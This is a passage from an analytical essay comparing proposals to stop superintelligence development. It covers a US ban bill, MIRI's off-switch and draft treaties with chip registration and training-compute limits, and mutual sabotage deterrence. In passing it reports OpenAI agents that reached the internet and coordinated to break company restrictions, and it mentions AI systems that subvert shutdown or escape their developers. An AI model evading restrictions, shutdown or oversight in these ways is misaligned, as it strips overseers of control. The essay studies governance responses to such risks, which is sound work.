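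*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, describes how the ban would be enforced at home. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier AI systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause would last until the agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. A company that tried to evade the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty," meaning forced dissolution. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

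Such penalties should deter American executives, who have a lot to lose and cannot easily hide a gigawatt data center. There is also some evidence that the government can act quickly. Miotti recounts that the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable both.

Monitoring would be harder. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A regulator would need to notice such an incident sooner than the company did, because supervising the destruction of a superintelligence is only useful if someone catches the system before it escapes.

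Only one item in the summary covers the bill's approach to other countries. The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sanders and Casar do not mention inspectors, a deadline for negotiations, or any response to a country that ignores the export controls. A declaration of policy leaves nearly all of that to the president and cannot bind the Chinese government.

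They also don't make the pause at home depend on other countries joining. ControlAI would presumably welcome the ban on superintelligence, but the pause on advanced AI would restrict what Leahy and Alfour call precursors in only one country. If Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the new agency would have to be set up very quickly for the pause to end before then.

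The definition of superintelligence causes a further difficulty abroad. Sanders and Casar include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that this already describes the leading models. Such a broad definition also undermines Miotti's claim about national interests, because most governments would want AI that is as good as a human at many tasks. American diplomats would be asking them to give up a useful technology, and could not count on fear of extinction to persuade them.

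### Governments that doubt the danger

Miotti's claim, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, depends on what leaders believe. Suppose a government thinks losing control would be 20 times as bad for it as a controllable superintelligence would be good. It will refrain from building superintelligence without outside pressure if it puts the chance of losing control above about 5 percent. If it puts the chance at 1 percent, building looks attractive, and to deter it, sanctions with an even chance of being imposed would have to do harm equal to about 1.6 times what it hoped to gain. Since the hoped-for gain is military and economic dominance, tariffs seem unlikely to be enough.

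Miotti's answer is mainly to change what governments believe. He writes that most policymakers have heard only AI executives' stories of enormous profits, and that political support for a ban is broader than many people realize. He mentions more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada, and three prominent Americans: Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen. The three Americans have all left government, though, and he names nobody from China or Russia, whose leaders would also have to be convinced.

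Leahy and Alfour argue that a powerful AI system, or the company that owns it, could seize power from the government. This might persuade leaders who dismiss talk of extinction, such as those of a ruling party that has spent decades preventing rivals from challenging it. But the party could respond by taking over the company and continuing the work under guard, which would protect it from the company's executives but not from an AI system that nobody can control.

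For governments that remain unconvinced, Leahy and Alfour fall back on verification and escalating consequences, since they agree that nobody should rely on an adversary's goodwill. This is sensible, but it brings back the enforcement problem that shared interest was supposed to reduce. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the monitoring such an agreement needs. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centers, and if it refused, other governments couldn't tell whether it was hiding a covert project.

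Like Scher and colleagues, the same paper predicts that better algorithms will eventually undermine limits on hardware, and it suggests that steering AI toward forms that favor defenders may be more feasible. Miotti shares the worry about hardware but concludes that governments should sign a treaty before monitoring becomes impossible, which he thinks could happen within a few years. For a 20-year ban to remain enforceable, the treaty would have to slow progress in algorithms and chips as well as forbid the final product. Algorithms and chips are the precursors that states most want to keep.

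## MIRI's two routes to a stop: a coordinated halt or threats of sabotage

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on governance at MIRI, start with a more modest request than ControlAI's treaty. They want the world to be able to stop AI development, even if it has not yet decided to. Their 2025 paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 related research questions.

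Under "Light-Touch," governments leave most decisions to the companies. MIRI still considered this close to the real situation in April 2026. Under "US National Project," the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere else. Under "Off Switch and Halt," states jointly build the means to shut AI down and later use them. Under "Threat of Sabotage," rival states keep each other's AI weak without a treaty by threatening to disable any project that looks dangerous. Barnett and Scher judged the risks of each scenario as follows, where "lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a global dictatorship.

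| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Only the halt and the sabotage standoff are meant to hold AI back, and they differ most in the risk of war. The halt's low rating for war risk probably assumes that members mostly comply, because Barnett and Scher list how governments should respond to a violation as an open research question. They suggest that the US government is best placed to answer it.

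### Building the switch before using it

Barnett and Scher define an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development worldwide, for decades if necessary. They separate building it from using it because they saw too little political will for a halt in 2025, but thought nearly everyone should want the option. A government that expects AI to go well may still want to track chips to keep them from terrorists, and it can help build the switch without agreeing that extinction is likely. Setting up the machinery could also take years, and an emergency might not leave enough time.

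This is politically clever, but it postpones fewer of the difficult steps than it seems to. Inspectors can't shut down a project they don't know about, so states would have to register their chips and open their data centers while their companies were still competing. They would also have to agree on who controls the switch. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. China would be very unlikely to help build a switch that only the US could use, and if the Security Council controlled it, any permanent member could veto its use.

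The switch also depends on several other conditions. Key decision makers must want it, which Barnett and Scher call the most difficult hurdle. Dangerous models must not already have spread, since closing data centers does not remove a model that anyone can download. One possible cutoff they suggest is that nobody should release a model that makes AI research five times faster. Dangerous work must still require many specialized chips. Governments also need to agree in advance on the signs that would justify pressing the switch, because false alarms would be damaging and pressing it too late would be fatal.

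Barnett and Scher expect a halt to have up to three stages. Governments first deal with any immediate danger, such as an AI system that has escaped its developer, although they might choose to stop before an emergency. Next comes a short-term pause of months to years. The United States could begin this alone if its lead were large enough, and the sacrifice would show other governments that it took the danger seriously. But a lead of about six months would leave very little time to negotiate inspections. The final stage is a moratorium that lasts years or decades and has to survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher want it to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later.

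### What a halt needs

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that would make up the switch. They fall into six groups: locating chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring how chips are used, monitoring developers by other means, keeping models and methods from spreading, and restraining research. The paper rates 15 measures as technologically ready and 12 as needing significant work. The other eight have no functional prototype.

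Most of the measures that are ready are things governments know how to do, such as tracking shipments from a factory, counting the chips in a data center, and using satellite images and electricity use to check that a factory has shut down. Many of the measures that are not ready would make a halt less intrusive, such as chips that report their own location or automated auditors that check a developer's work without exposing its secrets. A halt that began in 2025 would have depended heavily on people on site, who would have had to switch the chips off wherever they could not tell permitted work from prohibited work.

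These ratings cover only technology. Tracking the whereabouts and employers of leading researchers gets the top rating, although many democracies would find it hard to accept. No rating measures whether a government would let the inspectors in. MIRI's later draft treaties address that question.

Barnett and colleagues compare five plans, including *A Narrow Path*, and find that all require substantial control over chips. One of their own plans, a moratorium on chip production, avoids much of the monitoring problem because rival states can easily see whether a chip factory is running. They suggest it might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research.

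That seems optimistic. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030, which the moratorium would prevent. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, better algorithms alone would match the effect of that growth in just over four years.

Barnett and colleagues add that, as a last resort, a state might impose the chip moratorium unilaterally, and that rivals who know this may be more willing to coordinate. So even MIRI's cooperative route involves some implicit coercion. In an emergency where an AI system had spread to ordinary computers, governments might have to take more drastic measures, shutting down parts of the electrical grid or disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. Barnett and colleagues are not sure that even this would work.

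### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The sabotage scenario is based on a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

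They also think the threat of force could work without a treaty. Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the United States keeps control of the system, it could dominate China, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Either way, China has a reason to wreck the project. The United States can foresee this, so it has a reason not to try. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading AI states.

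The attacks would escalate in steps:

- **Espionage.** Spies read a developer's internal messages and get into its staff's phones and its buildings.
- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints and nobody is sure why.
- **Overt cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
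- **Physical attack.** Missiles or bombs hit the data center or its power supply.
- **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centers or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, but they doubt that anyone could defend against them. A data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, could cost several hundred billion dollars, and could be sabotaged during construction. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, put data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, limiting missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The threat of attack would also give states leverage to demand inspections, and eventually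 they might build joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

MAIM is not quite a halt, because states could keep developing any AI their rivals tolerated. Only a bid for dominance would provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher object that two countries that had stopped fearing each other might still build a misaligned superintelligence for economic reasons. Nobody would sabotage the project unless somebody recognized it as dangerous.

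### Whether the threats would deter anyone

For the standoff to hold, each state has to notice a dangerous project and disable it within the project's breakout time. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the technical paper, developed this into a seven-point test in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). It must be impossible to reach the forbidden result without crossing a red line, and rivals must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The state making the threat needs the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened loss must exceed the gain, and the target must take losses and gains into account when deciding what to do.

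Barnett and Scher point out that monitoring would require a lab to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet leaky enough for a rival's spies to follow its progress and sabotage it. Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers that part of the plan circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get inspections, and the threat isn't credible until inspections let the state detect breaches. He would move the red line back to things that outsiders can observe more easily, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. This would probably work better, but it would make MAIM much more like a halt, because states would be stopping advanced AI well before it threatened anybody.

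Hendrycks's example of a red line is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. Even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. Abecassis worries that this could happen too fast for a rival to respond, and that a developer could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. They note that American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to draw a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid with one.

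Unlike a blackout, which everybody notices, the automation of research happens gradually. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argued that AI coding agents had become so important to AI engineering that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress might already be visible. If so, developers are already in the gray area that worried Abecassis.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project, because developers watch training closely and can return to the last good copy of a model. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. He had yet to see a war game in which hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits his sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because the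 attacks would raise a rival's costs, push it toward less risky methods and reveal how determined it was. This is a fair defense of MAIM as a way to manage a race, but it is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a delayed superintelligence would still kill everyone.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that abandons its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Let *G* be the value of winning, *K* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it. If losing the project is the only penalty, trying is worthwhile whenever

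(1 − *s*) × *G* > *K*.

A state that values winning at 100 times the project's cost would attempt the project unless sabotage were more than 99 percent certain to work. If sabotage worked 90 percent of the time, rivals could deter that state only by also punishing every failed attempt with harm worth ten times the project's cost. Abecassis similarly expects that the threats would have to extend to targets outside AI, where escalation is harder to control. A government that feared losing control of its own system would place a much lower value on winning.

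The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than the name suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear standoff in which striking first becomes worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* is the damage if it does not, and *I* is the up-front cost. Leaving *I* aside, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success makes sense only for a prize worth nine times the damage. Both sides can therefore afford to wait. In the race to build human-level AI, the same model has no second strike to fear, because the winner dominates everyone else if it controls its AI and everyone is ruined if it does not. Waiting is no longer safe, and each side has a reason to act early.

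In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney likewise doubted that AI sabotage could be as reliable as the retaliation behind nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never relied on retaliation, because states would disable a threatening project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. That answers the objection about the analogy, but the target, unlike Iran, may have nuclear weapons, and a habit of striking early gives governments an incentive to act on thin evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are probably right, but clearer threats would not necessarily reduce the danger.

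Delaney later quantified the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after such an attack. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance of success, which he defines generously as a delay of only six months. For the standoff to last years or decades, he thinks both countries would need a way to verify that the other was complying, which an off switch would provide.

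The 2026 game-theory paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* helps show when verification would be enough. It models two states that can each race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In the case it calls "Trust," both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, a problem that inspections could solve. In "Preemption," which is most likely when the two are nearly level, each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, and the only stable outcome is a race. Inspections would not change that, because they would not make either state want to stop. The model does not include threats of sabotage, but something like them would be needed in this second case.

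### The same strike with and without a rule

Suppose missiles destroy the same data center in both of MIRI's scenarios. Under a halt, the country that owned it had accepted a limit, and inspectors had either found a violation or been refused entry. The attackers had closed their own projects too. The strike enforces a rule that everyone knew, and the country can avoid another strike by letting the inspectors back in.

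In the sabotage scenario, the attacker decides on its own that the target's project is a threat, perhaps from intelligence it cannot publish. The attacker may be running a similar project, so the target cannot tell whether it wants to prevent superintelligence or build it first. Delaney expects that China would probably provoke escalation if it attacked American projects while expanding its own. The target also has no obvious way to end the attacks, because no inspectors can confirm that it has stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja would call the strike self-defense against a bid for total power, but each government would judge for itself what counts as such a bid. Yudkowsky's strike on a holdout falls between the two cases, since the attackers would be bound by a published rule that the target had never accepted.

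A standoff could still develop into an agreed halt. Barnett and Scher think it would resemble an off switch if states let each other monitor their projects and dismantled some of their chips and factories. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see threats as a step toward enforceable agreements, because governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason. That is plausible, but an attack might instead persuade a government to hide its chips.

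The two routes also call for opposite approaches to lab security. A halt requires labs secure enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing dangerous models, and Barnett and Scher want research on how to achieve this. Delaney advises anyone who favors MAIM to avoid that level of security, so that rivals can see what a lab is doing and disable it with a cyberattack before resorting to missiles.

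## MIRI's draft treaties: tracking chips and restricting research

Barnett and Scher's off switch is a list of things governments would need to be able to do. MIRI has also written two drafts of an international agreement that would oblige governments to do them. The first appeared in 2025 on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, as a treaty for every country. The drafters warn that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law, and they leave many details to annexes they have not written. Scher and colleagues published the second draft that November. It keeps the fifteen articles and most of the numbers but puts the United States and China in charge.

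The numbers are admittedly guesses, and one of the most important soon changed. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described a working version that set the threshold for government monitoring at eight H100s, which the book also treats as clearly safe. Both published drafts allow sixteen.

### Who decides

The online treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Every member state has one vote in its general conference, and a 15-member executive council supervises the daily work. Five council seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects ten other states to two-year terms. Each council member has one vote and a majority decides nearly everything, so the five lack the veto they have at the UN.

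Under the November agreement, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. It acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical staff. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries hold most of the power over AI anyway, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

The difference matters most when one country suspects another of hiding something. Suppose American satellites photograph what looks like an undeclared data center in western China. Under the online treaty, the United States can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If eight of the fifteen council members agree, China has 24 hours to open the site, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. China must approve the individual inspectors, which gives it some room to delay. Under the November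 agreement, the same inspection needs consensus on a council where China holds one of the two seats. China could refuse, as could the United States if the roles were reversed.

Scher and colleagues rely on espionage to fill this gap. Members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their missile treaties, and the technical staff must pass everything they learn to both governments. These terms are formally weaker than the online treaty's, but they are probably closer to what the two governments would sign, since neither is likely to let eight other states order a search of its military bases.

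Taiwan complicates both versions, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear arms control. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### What the drafts prohibit

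Both drafts sort new training runs by size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are allowed without approval, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the published weights, but governments could try to stop people from substantially improving those models.

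The ban would rule out training runs as large as some already completed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted computation, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP, and set the limit low to leave a margin for error. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships to comply.

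For a run in the monitored range, the developer submits its code and lets officials examine its training data under supervision. Officials may ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if its abilities worry them. The online treaty lets a developer go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days. The November agreement instead requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and it limits the developer to techniques on an official whitelist. A university in Brazil would therefore need both superpowers' consent to train a medium-sized model, unless the technical staff had granted an exemption for that kind of work. Requiring written approval is safer than treating silence as consent, but other countries may see it as a way for the US and China to control their AI.

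### Finding the chips

Limits on training are enforceable only if inspectors know where the chips are. Both drafts therefore require governments to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary eight-chip servers. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work on the same task, so an owner cannot get around the rule by spreading them over several rooms.

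Governments have 120 days to gather these clusters and submit a chip registry with locations, quantities and serial numbers, which they must update every 90 days. Large data centers can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so nobody can write off chips and repair them later.

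Large sites are easy to find because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 needs the power supply of a small city. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one into a data center. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

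For smaller clusters, a government would have to rely on police work. It could require owners to report their chips and check the reports against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. It could also pay people to hand chips in, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and have undercover officers pose as buyers. The government would also have to convince other governments that it had declared its own chips. Sales records could help with this, since even a classified program probably bought its chips through a traceable supplier. They are less useful for tracing smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought at least 100,000 H100s into China.

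The November report includes a timetable for registering clusters, starting with the largest. It compares this timetable with the time a cluster of each size would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, using 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 |
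| 100 | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 |

At most of these sizes, governments would register a cluster before it could finish an illegal run. The timetable is weakest for clusters slightly too small for an early deadline. A cluster of 99 chips would not have to be registered until the second year, which is long enough for three illegal runs. The timetable also contradicts the text of the agreement, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. The timetable's longer deadline is surely more realistic. It would also do little harm at first, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025 would have been less capable than the best ones already in use, but that would change if algorithms kept improving.

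### Tracking new chips and checking their use

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make nearly all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could follow everything that leaves them. Both drafts require any factory that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips. Members may normally sell chips to each other, but not to countries outside the agreement. The drafts restrict chip-making machines more tightly than chips, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

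The November agreement also lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, but only if both the United States and China agree. A limit could help with the problem in Gan's model, where chips pile up during a pause and breakout time shrinks.

Inspectors then have to check that declared chips are running existing models and not training new ones. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, each group works on different data, and the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Groups running a finished model exchange little data, so a slow connection hardly affects them. In another method, the owner declares what the chips have been doing, and inspectors repeat a small part of the work elsewhere to see if the results match. Scher describes this research as early-stage. If no method gives enough assurance at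 a site, both drafts require its owner to switch off the chips.

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop self-reporting chips that a determined state could not secretly tamper with. Until then, people have to be on site, and both drafts allow less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies. Few governments would sign without that concession, but a rival would expect to find a covert project at these same facilities. Yudkowsky had refused to exempt militaries for much the same reason.

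### Why sixteen chips would not stay harmless

The drafts leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s alone because they are too slow to train a dangerous model. At half of peak speed, sixteen H100s perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15

operations per second. They would need about 126 million seconds, or four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. With less precise 8-bit arithmetic they could do it in two. Either way, few people would wait that long for a model worse than one they could download free.

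But the limit applies to computation, and the danger comes from capability. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, then after *t* years the time the sixteen chips need to match the original model is

1,460 / 3^*t* days.

After one year, that is 16 months, and after three years it is 54 days. After eight years, the same two servers could match Grok 4 in under four months, without anyone buying a chip and even if every inspection had gone perfectly.

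The officials running the agreement could respond by lowering the limit. Under both drafts, the head of the technical staff can do this immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. To offset improvements in algorithms, the limit would have to fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by the fourth year the limit would be around the capacity of a single home computer.

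The speed of this decline is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the required computation falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. After three years of progress, the sixteen chips would need six months at the slow end of that range and a week at the fast end. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery like that would reduce the sixteen chips' time from four years to under seven months, possibly without warning.

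Progress would probably be slower during a halt. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two innovations may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get bigger, so much of the measured progress may have come from the growth of computing power, which a halt would stop. If small clusters gained only a factor of 1.5 a year, the sixteen chips would still need 14 months after three years. This evidence is partly extrapolated, but it suggests that 54 days is closer to a worst case than a forecast. But the halt is supposed to last for decades, and even slow progress would eventually have the same effect.

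Better hardware would also let individuals afford more computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year. At that rate, the capacity of sixteen H100s would cost about $36,000 after ten years, and the drafters could no longer assume that very few individuals own that much.

### Restricting research

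For these reasons, both drafts restrict research as well as chips. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips and better ways to make them. They also cover research on training a model across many small sites, which would get around both the limit on clusters and the slow connections between chips. Officials decide which work may continue under supervision and which must stop.

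The online treaty is broader, restricting any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November agreement restricts only work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly encourages applied research in fields such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Scientists would find the narrower rule easier to accept, but it requires officials to predict where a line of research will lead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher published in June 2026, acknowledges that this is inherently difficult.

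A ban might also conflict with the right to free speech in the United States. Scher points to the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court.

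### Checking what researchers do

Known AI companies are easier to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check compliance, many of which assume that a company has declared itself and is cooperating. Such a company could host permanent auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has since 1978. To protect its trade secrets, it could also let an AI system read all of its code and alert inspectors only when something looks like forbidden research. Several employees from different divisions might have to certify regularly that the company is not doing such research, though Scher concedes that this would not stop a skilled cheat.

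A covert government project is much harder to find, because research requires few people and little equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under the November agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview such people and track where they work. If several leading researchers left their jobs and could not explain their new work, officials would have reason to investigate.

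Whistleblowers could reveal what outsiders cannot see, so both drafts protect them from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher's 2026 paper also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. In the November report, he and his colleagues worried that such payments might look like bribing citizens to betray their country. A large reward would matter less to someone who believed that the project might kill everyone. That belief would be more common in a world that had agreed to a halt, but a government starting a covert project would choose people who did not hold it.

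The whitelist of approved methods works even if nobody finds the secret laboratory. A hidden team might discover a much better training algorithm using a few undeclared chips, but it would need a large data center to get the full benefit. Inspectors at every declared data center would read the training code and reject any method not on the list, so the team would also need enough hidden chips for the final run. The whitelist is probably the best idea in the research rules, because it requires inspectors to monitor a limited number of large buildings rather than people's ideas.

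It is only a partial solution. The same paper cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A team could therefore do much of this work on half the hardware that the drafts let anyone own without supervision. The team would eventually want more chips, because some ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and trying to get those chips might expose it. But better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for the final training run, so a team that stayed hidden long enough might never need the chips in a monitored building.

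The law itself would discourage most people. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, three years' worth would take at least thirty years, about as long as Yudkowsky thought the world might need. Progress might slow less than that, because the researchers who continued in secret could be unusually able and well funded.

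### What remains unsolved

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. In his 2025 talk, he worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips before inspectors arrived and give them to a small team of top scientists. If a long public negotiation led governments to expect a treaty within a year, they would have time to prepare.

The plan also assumes that humans do the research. If AI systems can do it, a covert project needs only hidden chips and a copy of a capable model, and no longer has to recruit people who might talk to an inspector or a journalist. Scher and colleagues allowed existing models to keep running because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicted that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of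 AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

Inspectors would then have to watch what people ask existing models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. AI companies already scan their customers' requests for certain kinds of misuse, but proving to a foreign government that every request has been scanned is much harder. These checks would not cover models small enough to run on a home computer. The drafts have become harder to enforce since MIRI published them, and will probably become harder still with further delay.

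### Would a halt require a surveillance state?

A critic of indefinite pauses had already raised this problem in 2023. The critic argued that AI could make a country so rich that some governments would break any agreement, just as some insist on remaining tax havens, and that the cost of training would keep falling until people all over the world could afford it. The critic estimated that better algorithms might eventually produce a human-level AI with only 10^24 FLOP, which then cost around $1 million. MIRI's drafts set their limit for legal training at the same amount of compute. In the critic's view, keeping AI from everyone who could afford it for more than a few decades would plausibly require a world government and a global police state, and the damage to political culture might outlast the pause. The critic would accept this if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but did not think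 the evidence came close to showing that.

Scher and colleagues would agree that governments should not monitor home computers. They see this as a reason to restrict research early, since watching several thousand specialists is much less intrusive than watching every computer owner. The critic regarded such restrictions as part of the police state, because much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and ideas that people share online. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether governments could restrict a small field for decades without expanding their powers. The Atomic Energy Act is some evidence that governments can, but nuclear physicists also needed uranium to build anything.

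Scher and colleagues also answer the charge of authoritarianism. They admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, and propose international oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. The November draft is a little milder than the online treaty, since it lets officials monitor where researchers work but no longer mentions their whereabouts. Their main argument is that not halting would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it.

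This reply is weaker than it looks because it applies only if the superintelligence obeys its owners. MIRI thinks it almost certainly would not and that everyone would die. MIRI's answer must therefore be that extinction is worse than surveillance, which the critic never denied. The argument about concentration of power better suits people who expect companies to solve alignment but do not want a handful of executives to own the superintelligence.

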